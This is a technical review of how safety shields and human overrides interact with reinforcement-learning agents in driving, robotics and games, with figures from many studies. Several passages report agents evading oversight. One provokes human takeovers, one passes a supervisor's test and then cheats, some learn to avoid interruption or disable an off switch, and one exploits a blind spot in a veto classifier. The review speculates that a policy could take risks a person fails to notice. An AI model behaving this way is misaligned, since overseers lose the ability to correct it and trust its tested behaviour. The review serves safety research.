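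In the same table, a human expert had 0.03 violations per episode, one twenty-fifth of RAIL's rate. This is based on about an hour of driving in Huang and colleagues' study. The expert in Li and colleagues' study had 0.16, about five times as many. By either figure, the learned policies were much less safe in the simulator than an experienced driver.

In a second driving simulator, CARLA, RAIL had more safety violations (12.38) than HACO (12.14) or HAIM-DRL (11.25), although it completed more trips (41 per cent, against 35 and 38). A shield tuned in one simulator evidently doesn't guarantee fewer violations in another.

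Wasif and colleagues also removed parts of RAIL to see which mattered. Violations per episode rose from 0.75 to 1.02 without the collision warning, and to 1.10 when a fixed choice of shield replaced the learning program. HAIM-DRL had 0.76 without any shield, so in ordinary driving RAIL needed a well-tuned shield to match it.

When Wasif and colleagues removed the penalty for using the shield, the system overused the shield. Average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and the success rate from 0.85 to 0.74. Violations fell slightly, to 0.72, so a designer who looked only at violations would have preferred this version.

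A policy can also rely too much on human intervention. When Li and colleagues removed HACO's penalty for human interventions, the policy learned to trigger takeovers by driving toward the edge of the road. When tested without a human, it never reached its destination.

### Other tests of a shield or an automatic helper

The most recent test on real hardware involves a humanoid robot operating electrical switches. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, placed a barrier-function filter between a remote operator and the robot's arm. The operator chooses a target switch, and the filter keeps the tool at least 5 centimetres from the neighbouring switches. If the operator keeps pushing towards a forbidden switch, the arm returns to its starting position and stays there until the operator authorises further movement.

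This prevents a mistaken command that is still active from restarting the motion. It suits a robot that can safely withdraw its arm and wait, but a car at 20 m/s can do the equivalent only if it has room to stop.

In simulation, all nine trials with the filter were completed safely, compared with five of nine without it. The trials were paired, and the outcomes differed in only four pairs. If the filter had no effect, all four would favour the same condition by chance one time in eight. On the real robot, the operator completed 10 of 12 rounds and never activated the wrong switch.

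Shields can also guard against harms that are harder to describe than a collision. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) demonstrates a learned filter while a person remotely controls a robot arm holding an open bag of sweets. When the operator pulled the bag up sharply by its base, the filter blocked the movement and the sweets stayed inside. When the operator moved the bag from side to side, the filter only slowed the movement. The demonstration did not compare groups of users.

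An automatic layer that is not a safety shield can also take over much of a human supervisor's work. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. Their system learns when to let the policy act, when to guide the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and when to run a scripted plan. A person can still override the system.

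With an automatic layer, the human intervention rate was 0.77 per cent, compared with 54.03 per cent when a person made all corrections. Average task success was also higher, at 89.67 per cent versus 83.67 per cent. But the automatic layer learns to complete tasks and does not check commands against a safe set. The result shows that automation can reduce a supervisor's workload, but it is unclear how well someone who intervenes so rarely would handle an emergency.

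Other studies vary how a person and an automatic system share control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares manual steering in a simulator with haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both act on the wheel, and traded control, in which they take turns. It varies the human's role and has no separate shield to switch on or off.

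### The missing four-way comparison

To measure how the two safeguards interact, an experiment would run the same learned agent on the same task under four conditions: neither safeguard, only the shield, only the human, and both. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The table shows which conditions the main studies cover. Where a study has no learned agent to override, the table counts its human operator as the "human".

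| Study | Neither | Shield only | Human only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | No | Without safety results | Yes | Yes |
| Guler and colleagues | On different tasks | On different tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Wasif and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The racing study came close. To choose a setting for their smooth filter, Oh and colleagues let a learned policy race in place of the human drivers for ten minutes at each of ten settings. They reported how large the filter's corrections were and how smooth the ride was, but not how many failures occurred. Guler and colleagues tested all four combinations of shield and human, but without a person the arm followed a fixed path and the tasks were different.

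Suppose an unprotected agent crashes in 100 of 1,000 staged emergencies. With only a human, the number falls to 20, and with both safeguards it falls to 8. The shield clearly helps, but without a shield-only condition we can't tell whether the human still contributes anything once the shield is there.

If the shield alone would allow 10 crashes, the human prevents only two of them, leaving eight. Two independent safeguards would have left 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 crashes, so the human is much less effective behind the shield than alone. The human may have become less attentive, or both safeguards may miss the same hazards. If the shield alone would allow only 6 crashes, adding the human has increased the number of crashes, perhaps through wrong releases.

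Such an experiment would have to be large, because distinguishing 2 crashes per 1,000 emergencies from 8 per 1,000 takes about 2,200 emergencies per condition for the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the emergencies in the two conditions with a human were divided among as many people as took part in the racing study, each person would face more than 50. People who face that many in a few sessions will probably stay far more alert than a driver who faces one in several years.

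## What does the agent learn from being corrected?

When a shield or a person corrects an agent during training, the correction also changes what the agent learns. When Li and colleagues stopped penalising takeovers, for example, HACO's policy learned to provoke them. The effect depends mainly on what the training software records after a correction and which algorithm learns from that record.

### What goes into the training record

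After each step, the software normally stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the agent was corrected, the software could store either the action the agent proposed or the one the machine executed.

Suppose the example car is 26 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. The policy proposes to hold speed, but the shield brakes fully. The car ends the cycle 24.04 metres from the obstacle at 19.2 m/s. If the reward is the distance travelled in metres, the car earns 1.96 for that cycle. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to record such a step. The table applies them to the car, with a penalty of 10.

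| What the software stores | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Hold speed | 1.96 | 24.04 m, 19.2 m/s |
| Proposed action and a penalty | Hold speed | −8.04 | 24.04 m, 19.2 m/s |
| Executed action | Full braking | 1.96 | 24.04 m, 19.2 m/s |
| Both, as two records | Full braking | 1.96 | 24.04 m, 19.2 m/s |
| | Hold speed | 2.00 (estimated) | 24.00 m, 20 m/s (estimated) |

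In the first record, holding speed slows the car down, which is true only while the shield is running. The penalty doesn't correct that error, but it lowers the agent's reward for proposing to hold speed. The third record is true with or without a shield, but the agent learns nothing from it about holding speed. The last method adds a simulated record of what the blocked action would have done. Hamilton and colleagues left this method for future work.

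A pre-shield avoids the choice, because the machine always executes the action the agent picks. In the lava experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained this way reached a high reward early, with few violations. But agents trained with a pre-shield gain little or no experience of the actions it removes.

### One corrected step in two kinds of learner

An off-policy learner can learn from actions that something else chose. The standard example is Q-learning, which keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow. After each step it moves the value of the stored action towards

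r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward and the "max" picks the best action in the next state s′. Suppose "hold speed" and "full braking" both have a value of 6 at 26 metres, γ is 0.9, the best value in the next state is 10, and each update covers half the distance to the target. Without a penalty the target is 1.96 + 9 = 10.96.

- If the software stores the proposed action, the value of holding speed rises to 8.48. The agent becomes more likely to propose it again.
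- With the penalty, the target is 0.96 and the value of holding speed falls to 3.48. The agent will now prefer to brake.
- If the software stores the executed action, the value of full braking rises to 8.48 and holding speed stays at 6.

The third method works here only because the value of holding speed started low. If it had started at 12, it would have stayed at 12, because the shield never lets the car hold speed at 26 metres. The agent would then have kept proposing to hold speed.

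An on-policy learner learns from actions its current policy chose, and makes those that turned out better than expected more likely. PPO, the algorithm in the RAIL comparison, is on-policy. Suppose the policy would hold speed with probability 0.8, brake gently with 0.15 and brake fully with 0.05. It proposes holding speed, but the shield brakes instead, and the step turns out better than expected. If the software stores the proposal as the action taken, training makes holding speed even more likely.

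Storing the executed action causes a different problem for on-policy learners. Full braking would appear in 85 per cent of the records from this state, although the policy chooses it only 5 per cent of the time. The on-policy calculation is correct only if these figures match, so it would adjust the policy wrongly. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) therefore says that on-policy learners must store the proposed action, while off-policy learners can store either.

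Hamilton and colleagues' results agree. In one of their spacecraft-docking tests, PPO agents trained on executed actions never docked, with or without the shield. In a simpler task, balancing a pendulum for 200 steps, agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the shield but averaged only 65 without it.

### Learners that ignore a stop button and learners that avoid it

After a person interrupts an agent, the designer usually wants it to behave as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so that it has no reason to avoid the person or the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* calls an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, however often people interrupt its training.

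In an example adapted from theirs, a warehouse robot can sort boxes at a bench for a reward of 0.9 per step. It can instead pick up a large box for a reward of 1, carry it through a doorway on the next step for another 1, and return to its starting point. Half the time, a supervisor stops the robot in the doorway, and it earns nothing for that step and starts again. A reward counts half as much for each step it is delayed (γ = 0.5).

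| Plan | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Always sort at the bench | 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 |
| Always use the doorway, with no interruptions | 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 |
| Always use the doorway, interrupted half the time | V = 1 + 0.25 + 0.25V, so V ≈ 1.67 |

If the software records "stop" as the action whenever the supervisor intervenes, Q-learning learns to choose the doorway. Its update for picking up the box uses the best action available in the doorway, whichever action the robot executed there. Sarsa, a closely related on-policy algorithm, uses the action that the robot executed next. Half the time this is "stop", so Sarsa learns to stay at the bench, where nobody interrupts the robot. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by changing the update to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed.

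What the software records affects what the agent learns as much as the algorithm does. If the software stores "go through the doorway" even when the supervisor stopped the robot, that action yields no reward half the time in the data, so a Q-learning agent learns to stay at the bench too.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if interruptions always succeed. They therefore let the agent ignore some stop commands. In one version, the probability that a command works after t steps is 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of stop commands after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share but slows exploration. Few engineers would accept a stop button designed to fail occasionally, so the guarantee suits training in simulation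 better than on a real machine.

### A general theory of modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to shields, human interventions and even damaged hardware. They add one function to the standard model of reinforcement learning:

P_A(a | π, s).

This is the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without any correction it equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a. A shield or a person changes it. If the software records executed actions, learners fall into three groups:

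- Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa ignore corrections. The equations they solve do not contain P_A, so they learn the policy that would be best if nothing changed their actions.
- Ordinary Sarsa takes account of corrections in later steps but not in the current one. It can therefore learn to steer towards states where corrections are rarer.
- Methods that compare whole policies by their total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt to corrections completely. They can learn to avoid supervised states and also to change their proposals so that they don't trigger a correction.

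Langlois and Everitt demonstrated the difference in a small simulated task. An agent chooses between a practice job and a real one, and each has a flaw that lets the agent earn an extra point by cheating. Honest work earns 0 on the practice job and 2 on the real one. If the agent picks the real job, a supervisor first tests its policy on the practice job. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent receives a reward of −3. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

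| Learner | Job chosen | Practice policy | Real-job policy | Reward for this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and repaired Sarsa | Real | Cheat | Cheat | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Practice | Cheat | Cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Cheat | 3 |

Evolution strategies found a policy that passes the supervisor's test and then cheats. Langlois and Everitt argue that the lowest-scoring learners may be preferable, because their repeated failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

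Ignoring corrections also has a drawback, because an algorithm that ignores modified actions can't distinguish a supervisor's command from damage to its own controls. In two further tests, the learners that left their off switch alone also drank simulated whisky that made their later actions random, while the learners that avoided the whisky disabled the off switch.

The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa again assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A strict shield prevents this, so the proofs do not show that either algorithm will ignore such a shield.

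### Shield dependence

Shield dependence means that an agent is safe or successful only while its shield is running. Hamilton and colleagues ran an early large test of this in a 2022 study. They trained 880 agents, using 10 random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, shield and training record, and tested each finished agent 100 times, with and without the shield.

In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches the target. The table gives success rates for PPO agents whose shield checked each action by simulating its fallback.

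| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in 2D, though it also lowered success with the shield on. In 3D, the penalised agents did as well without the shield as with it. Whether an agent became dependent on the shield varied with its random seed, so one successful training run is weak evidence about the next.

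Success rates can also hide unsafe behaviour. Agents trained without a penalty but with another shield, which used a precomputed safe set, docked in 2D about as often when the shield was removed (0.83) as when it was active (0.85). But without the shield they broke the safety limits about 155 times per episode, compared with about once for penalised agents, because they had never had a reason to slow down. Training with the shield was not the main cause, since agents trained with neither a shield nor a penalty committed about 132 violations.

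Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO agents depended on the shield more than agents trained with SAC, an off-policy algorithm. But in the 2D test with the precomputed safe set, SAC agents docked in fewer than 6 per cent of runs under every setting, so that test is weak evidence of whether they needed the shield to succeed. Overall, agents trained without a shield but with a penalty for violations were consistently among the best when tested without one. Where training has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a shield and penalising the agent whenever the shield intervenes.

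Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues later varied the size of the penalty. They used PPO to train simulated quadrotor drones to fly a figure of eight, and penalised each correction in proportion to the square of its size. The highest possible return was 250.

| Penalty weight | Return with shield | Return without shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

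A designer who tuned the penalty with the shield on would choose a weight of 1, and the drone would fail almost completely without its shield. A weight of 10 lowers the return by about 2 per cent but prevents the drop in return when the shield is removed. Even then, the drones broke safety limits without the shield, so an unchanged return does not mean an agent has learned to be safe.

Training without the shield has a drawback too. The drones trained that way scored between 207 and 229 on their own, but only between 199 and 210 once Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added the shield. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a shield changes the environment, so a policy that was best without it may no longer be best. The paper proposes using a model of the environment and the shield to simulate retraining while the agent runs.

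Dependence on the shield does little harm if the shield never stops running, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume. A human override can break that assumption. If a driver switches off the shield and leaves the learned policy in control, the policy may hold its speed at 26 metres because braking always followed in training. This is an inference, since the experiments did not include a person. Still, a control that switches off the shield should also disengage the agent, unless engineers have tested the agent without the shield.

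### Does a shield limit what the agent can achieve?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proves that blocking actions need not limit how good a policy can become. If the shield is perfect, the best policy an agent can learn behind it earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe, provided the learned policy is run through the same shield.

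A perfect shield replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An agent behind it can therefore still choose any safe action, and any other proposal also ends in a safe action. The best result over all proposals is the same as the best result over all safe actions:

max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a),

where φ(s, a) is the action that the shield issues. This holds in every state, so the two learning problems have the same optimal value.

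The proof assumes that the shield knows the largest possible safe set, training starts inside that set, the environment follows fixed rules, and rewards are bounded. It also assumes that the learning algorithm would converge without a shield. The result describes where learning ends up, but not how long it takes.

The example car's shield does not qualify, because it brakes even when the car could safely swerve. A policy trained with this shield can't learn to swerve at that distance, so it may perform worse than the best safe policy.

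The proof also holds if the agent depends completely on the shield. At 26 metres, the shield replaces "hold speed" with full braking, so "hold speed" and "full braking" earn the same reward and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Penalising corrections gives it a reason to choose full braking itself.

Oh, Nguyen, and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated driving tasks with five random seeds each. They could not compute a perfect shield, so they used two approximations. One simulated its fallback before allowing an action, and agents trained behind it had no safety violations. The other relied on a learned estimate of danger and let some violations through, though fewer than either comparison method. Agents behind both shields earned at least as much reward as those trained without one.

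*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to two competing players. If both have perfect shields and neither can do better by changing policy with the shields in place, then neither can do better by switching to any other safe policy. In simulated games between four-legged robots, the paper's method had the highest win rate against eight other safe-learning methods. The proof assumes that the opponent also plays safely, which on a road would mean that other drivers never take unnecessary risks.

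### Training a shield on human vetoes

A person's corrections can also train a shield. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this with three Atari games. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and replaced any action that would cause a "catastrophe" with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty each time. A classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions then supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

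A catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, or shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The classifier prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong classifier also worked on other agents, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone.

Supervision was less successful in Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level. It reduced the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An early version failed after 16 million frames. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level, and by trial and error it found a corner of the screen where the classifier had not been trained well enough to recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained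 the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that still received penalties but were no longer blocked after the initial human supervision ended. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game sometimes assigned the forbidden action a probability as high as 0.3. Tests with learning switched off suggested that continued training made the agent forget what it had learned about danger. Penalties therefore do not make it safe to remove the shield from an agent that is still learning.

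The method also needs a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, the person had to watch for 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone, there would have been about 100,000 observations per catastrophe instead of 166, and the person would have had to watch for 110 days.

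In all three games, the person could prevent a catastrophe by changing the action just before it, and could slow the game down to do so. Neither is true of the example car, which travels 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds each decision took.

### When a shield and a person correct the same agent

Most of these experiments used only one source of correction at a time. RAIL uses both a shield and human override, but its tests had no shield-only condition, so they can't show what the policy learned from each. The effects of combining them are therefore largely conjecture, although experiments have shown some of the mechanisms separately.

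Suppose a smooth shield starts braking at 44 metres, while the driver prefers to wait and change lanes at 35. The shield corrects the policy if it holds speed, and the driver presses the accelerator if it brakes. If both corrections carry a penalty, the agent is penalised either way at 44 metres, and the policy with the lowest total penalty may be to stay far behind all other traffic. The driver may also have been wrong to override the braking, but a single penalty is the same whether or not the override was justified. Designers would do better to record the agent's proposal, the shield's output, the driver's command and the executed action separately, along with any later judgement about who was right.

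Separate records would also let the agent learn differently from each source. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can sometimes choose whether a learner ignores a correction or adapts to it. With Q-learning, storing the executed action after a human stop gives the agent no reason to avoid the person, while storing the proposed action after a shield correction teaches it what the shield will do. This works only if the shield's response depends on the policy's choices in the current state and not on its choices in other states. Langlois and Everitt did not test an agent with both kinds of correction.

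A classifier trained on a person's vetoes will probably inherit that person's blind spots. The Road Runner labels show that human mistakes can weaken such a classifier. If fog hides a stopped car from the driver, the driver won't veto the approach, and the software will record a dangerous action as safe. A classifier trained on such records would fail in the same conditions as the driver, even though the second safeguard was supposed to prevent this kind of common-cause failure.

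An existing shield would make the vetoes rarer as well. If it caught 99 of every 100 dangerous proposals in a task like Pong, the person would have to watch for about 18 days instead of 4.4 hours to collect the same number of examples. Those examples would come only from cases the shield had missed, so a classifier trained on them might be a useful addition to the shield but would be a poor replacement for it.

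Finally, an agent may learn to avoid triggering a penalty without avoiding the danger. If the trigger is a correctly measured safety margin, the agent can avoid the penalty only by keeping its distance. A human takeover depends on what the person notices, so an agent could also avoid it by taking risks that the person doesn't see. The evolution strategies that behaved well only under test found this kind of solution in a small simulation. It is unknown whether a driving policy would do the same, but it would be more likely if the policy could observe the driver's attention, for instance through a cabin camera. Designers can reduce the risk by withholding that information from the policy and by basing penalties on the measured margin, even when nobody intervenes.

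## Which hazards does a shield miss or cause?

A shield can let an unsafe command through if its rules, model or sensor data are wrong, and there may be no warning until the machine is already in a dangerous situation. A person can help only if they get information the shield lacks in time to act on it.

### A harm that no rule covers

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) show in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* how little a single rule can cover. They trained a simulated robot to drive to a target, then removed its laser-ranging data, after which it collided in 78 per cent of runs. A shield with a single rule against collisions cut this to zero. But the robot reached its target in only 40 per cent of runs, because in many runs that would otherwise have ended in a collision, it moved back and forth until time ran out. The rule allowed this behaviour, which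 would be harmless in an empty room but dangerous for a car at a junction.

Designers can't list every harm in advance. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) therefore starts with an empty shield. Whenever an agent causes a catastrophe, the software stores the state and action in a table, then blocks that action in that state for every agent that shares the table. In a small simulated world, agents with this shield caused fewer catastrophes than agents trained with PPO or several safe-learning methods.

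The first catastrophe still happens, and the table helps only if exactly the same state recurs, which almost never happens on a real road. The software must also store the right action. If the example car hits the stopped car, it takes its last action within 2 metres of the obstacle, but the crash became unavoidable at about 25 metres, so blocking that last action would not prevent it. Shperberg and colleagues assume that a simulator or an accident investigator can identify the real mistake.

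Other harms are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. The method in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* works from camera images. Its filter kept sweets in an open bag, and the same method can stop a robot from toppling cluttered objects. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user choose the forbidden outcome while the robot is running, by supplying an image of it. The filter then avoids situations that its learned model represents as similar. This adds the assumption that situations the model represents as similar are also similarly dangerous, and the user still has to think of the outcome first.

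A person can often catch this kind of failure if there is time. A driver may have several seconds to react to a cyclist wobbling ahead, but much less time if a dog runs into the road.

### When no action is allowed

Adding the missing rule can create a new problem. To stop the back-and-forth movement, Kim, Corsi and colleagues forbade their robot from repeating an action in the same place within a set number of steps. With this rule, and a shield that picked the safe action closest to the agent's choice, the robot without laser data reached its target in 69 per cent of runs. But the rule removes each recent action from the robot's options in that place, and eventually it may have none left.

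How often the robot ran out of allowed actions depended on how finely the software distinguished one action from another. With a memory of 100 steps, this happened in 336 of 500 test episodes on the coarsest setting, in 30 on a finer one and in none on the finest. A formal check nevertheless proved that the finest setting could also fail. Even if the episodes were independent, 500 without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 170.

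The check works like the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to derive a shield, with the sensor readings and the shield's memory as the opponent's moves. Engineers run the check before deploying the robot. It assumes they can predict the robot's next position exactly, and it can't make up for poor sensors. Even with the full set of rules, the robot without laser data collided in about 1 per cent of runs, because the shield's own laser beams were too sparse to detect every obstacle.

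Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, reduce the problem by also forbidding dead ends, the states from which the agent can no longer be sure of reaching its goal. The shield then needs to know exactly which state changes are possible, whereas a model that includes some impossible changes would be good enough for a rule that only forbids bad states.

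Unlike most failures, this one is easy for the software to detect, because its search for a safe action finds none. It can then alert a person, which may be enough for a slow robot. But if the example car is 20 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, no braking command can pass the check, and at constant speed the car would hit the obstacle in one second.

### A road more slippery than the model

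The example shield assumes that full braking decelerates the car at 8 m/s². If the road allows only b and the car has too little room to stop, with d metres left, it hits the obstacle at

√(v² − 2bd).

The table shows what happens if the shield starts full braking at 26 metres, and how early it would have needed to act given the true value.

| Actual deceleration | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact | Gap at which the shield should act |
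|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | Stops 1 m short | 27 m |
| 6 m/s² | 33 m | 9.4 m/s | 35 m |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 11.8 m/s | 42 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 13.9 m/s | 52 m |
| 2 m/s² | 100 m | 17.2 m/s | 102 m |

At 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, with almost half of its kinetic energy left.

The first sign of a problem comes when the brakes come on and the measured deceleration is half the commanded value. By then the car is 1.5 seconds from impact. The driver can't brake any harder, and steering also needs grip. If they take 0.87 seconds to respond, about 10 metres remain. But they may have noticed rain or snow minutes earlier and slowed down. At 14 m/s, the car could stop in less than 25 metres even if it decelerated at 4 m/s². Clear ice is harder to see, so the driver may overestimate the grip as much as the shield does.

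### Shields that adapt while running

A shield that always assumed a deceleration of 4 m/s² would brake 25 metres too early on a dry road. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as it gathers evidence. In the paper's example, a train must stop before a set point. The train's actual acceleration is an unknown linear function of the commanded one, and noisy measurements gradually narrow the range of possible functions. The shield always assumes the weakest braking still plausible. For the car, it might act at 52 metres at first, at 35 once the measurements supported 6 m/s², and at 27 once they supported 8.

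The engineers prove the shield safe in advance for every value the bounds can take, so it needs no new proof while the train runs. The guarantee is probabilistic because noise can make the estimate wrong. It also relies on additional assumptions about the form of the unknown function and the size of the noise.

Tyre behaviour would violate the assumption of a linear function. Gentle braking works much the same on wet and dry roads, because grip matters only when braking requires more of it than the road can supply. A shield could therefore record hundreds of gentle stops and learn little about the emergency stops it is meant to handle.

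Conditions can also change after the shield has relaxed. For a train on a track with varying slope, Feng and colleagues assume a limit on how quickly the slope can change with distance, and the shield becomes more cautious as the train moves away from its last measurement. Road grip can change within a metre where a patch of ice begins, so a similar limit on grip would have to be very loose.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, replace the engineer's formula with a learned model that keeps adjusting to recent movements. If the robot is close to a hazard, the shield works through four steps:

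1. It draws several candidate actions from the policy.
2. It predicts the next state for each one.
3. It subtracts a safety margin based on how wrong its recent predictions were.
4. It picks at random from the best actions that still pass or, if none passes, takes the one with the best score.

During training, Kwon and colleagues varied gravity, friction, mass and two other properties of simulated robots between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. The shield, combined with training that discouraged risky actions, balanced reward and safety violations better than six existing methods, even though those methods received the true values of the properties. The shield ran its full check in 7 to 29 per cent of steps, depending on the task, and episodes took 5 to 45 per cent longer to compute.

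The shield's guarantee still allows violations. Kwon and colleagues set the failure probability to 2 per cent, which limits violations to 2 per cent of steps in the long run, provided that a safe action always exists and the error margins are accurate. At ten steps a second, this would allow one violation every five seconds on average. The shield also typically looks only one or two steps ahead. The example car travels 4 metres in two steps but needs 25 metres to stop. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people trust the guarantee where the training data were sparse.

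*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that keeps updating its estimates of risk from experience. If such a shield blocks an action every time the agent proposes it, it gathers no new evidence about that action and may keep blocking it needlessly. The agent therefore has to try some actions the shield would block, which reduces safety.

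A driver is unlikely to notice that an adaptive shield has become too permissive, because the car behaves normally until it has to brake hard. It might help to display the braking strength the shield currently relies on. A driver who saw a figure for dry roads while approaching an icy bridge would have good reason to slow down.

### A hazard that the shield can't detect

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a learned filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With both a thermal and an ordinary camera, the filter did so in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials because the images showed too little about the temperature.

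In another test, the arm tipped an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The researchers ran 50 trials with a full bottle and let the arm pour, to test the software's predictions. With only a camera, the software predicted a less than 20 per cent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor as well, it made this mistake once.

The remedies worked, but they made the robot more cautious. For the wax, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy trained the filter with thermal images, then ran it with only the ordinary camera. The filter now lifted the pan every time, but often too early and at widely varying temperatures. It had learned to prevent overheating but could not detect when the wax was close to overheating. For the rice, they lowered the predicted risk at which the filter stepped in, aiming to let through about 12 per cent of spills. The arm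 then spilled rice in 14 per cent of trials with a full bottle, but the camera-only filter blocked 82 per cent of pours from an empty one, compared with 40 per cent when it had the touch sensor.

A shield can also deal with missing information by tracking every state the machine could be in, given its observations so far, and allowing an action only if it is safe in all of them. Carr and colleagues tested this on six simulated grid tasks in which the agent could observe only part of its surroundings. On average, unshielded agents broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes and still committed 1,023 violations after training. Shielded agents never broke it. An unshielded agent still made unsafe choices when it was given the list of possible states.

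This guarantee also depends on a complete model, although the model doesn't need probabilities. The method can make a machine very cautious, because the possible states on a city street include a child behind every parked van. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a set of likely states that contains the true one with a probability the designer chooses. At 95 per cent, the true state would be missing from the set about one time in twenty.

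Learned shields can also miss a hazard that the camera has recorded. Many of them rely on a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. The compression may discard an obstacle. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze that contained one movable block. They compared shields with three different sources of input, each set to accept about 2 per cent of hazardous actions.

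| Source of the filter's input | Hazardous actions accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2 per cent target, but that target is an average over every kind of hazard. The ball's position and speed are enough to predict a collision with a wall, but only the images show the block. The first filter therefore missed hazards caused by the block more than eight times as often as hazards in general. The separate network kept the block in its summary and refused about half as many safe actions. The test covered only one simulated maze, and Mootz and colleagues calibrated the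 filters on random actions, which may differ from those a planner would propose.

An attacker can cause the same errors on purpose by making a sensor report an obstacle that isn't there or hiding one that is. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites attacks on every stage of systems built around a learned model, from the training data to later updates. RAIL's shield reduced successful attacks in simulation but did not eliminate them. The survey also warns that components that share a learned representation can fail together. If the policy and the shield both rely on a world model that no longer represents the stopped car, the policy will drive towards the car and the shield will not intervene.

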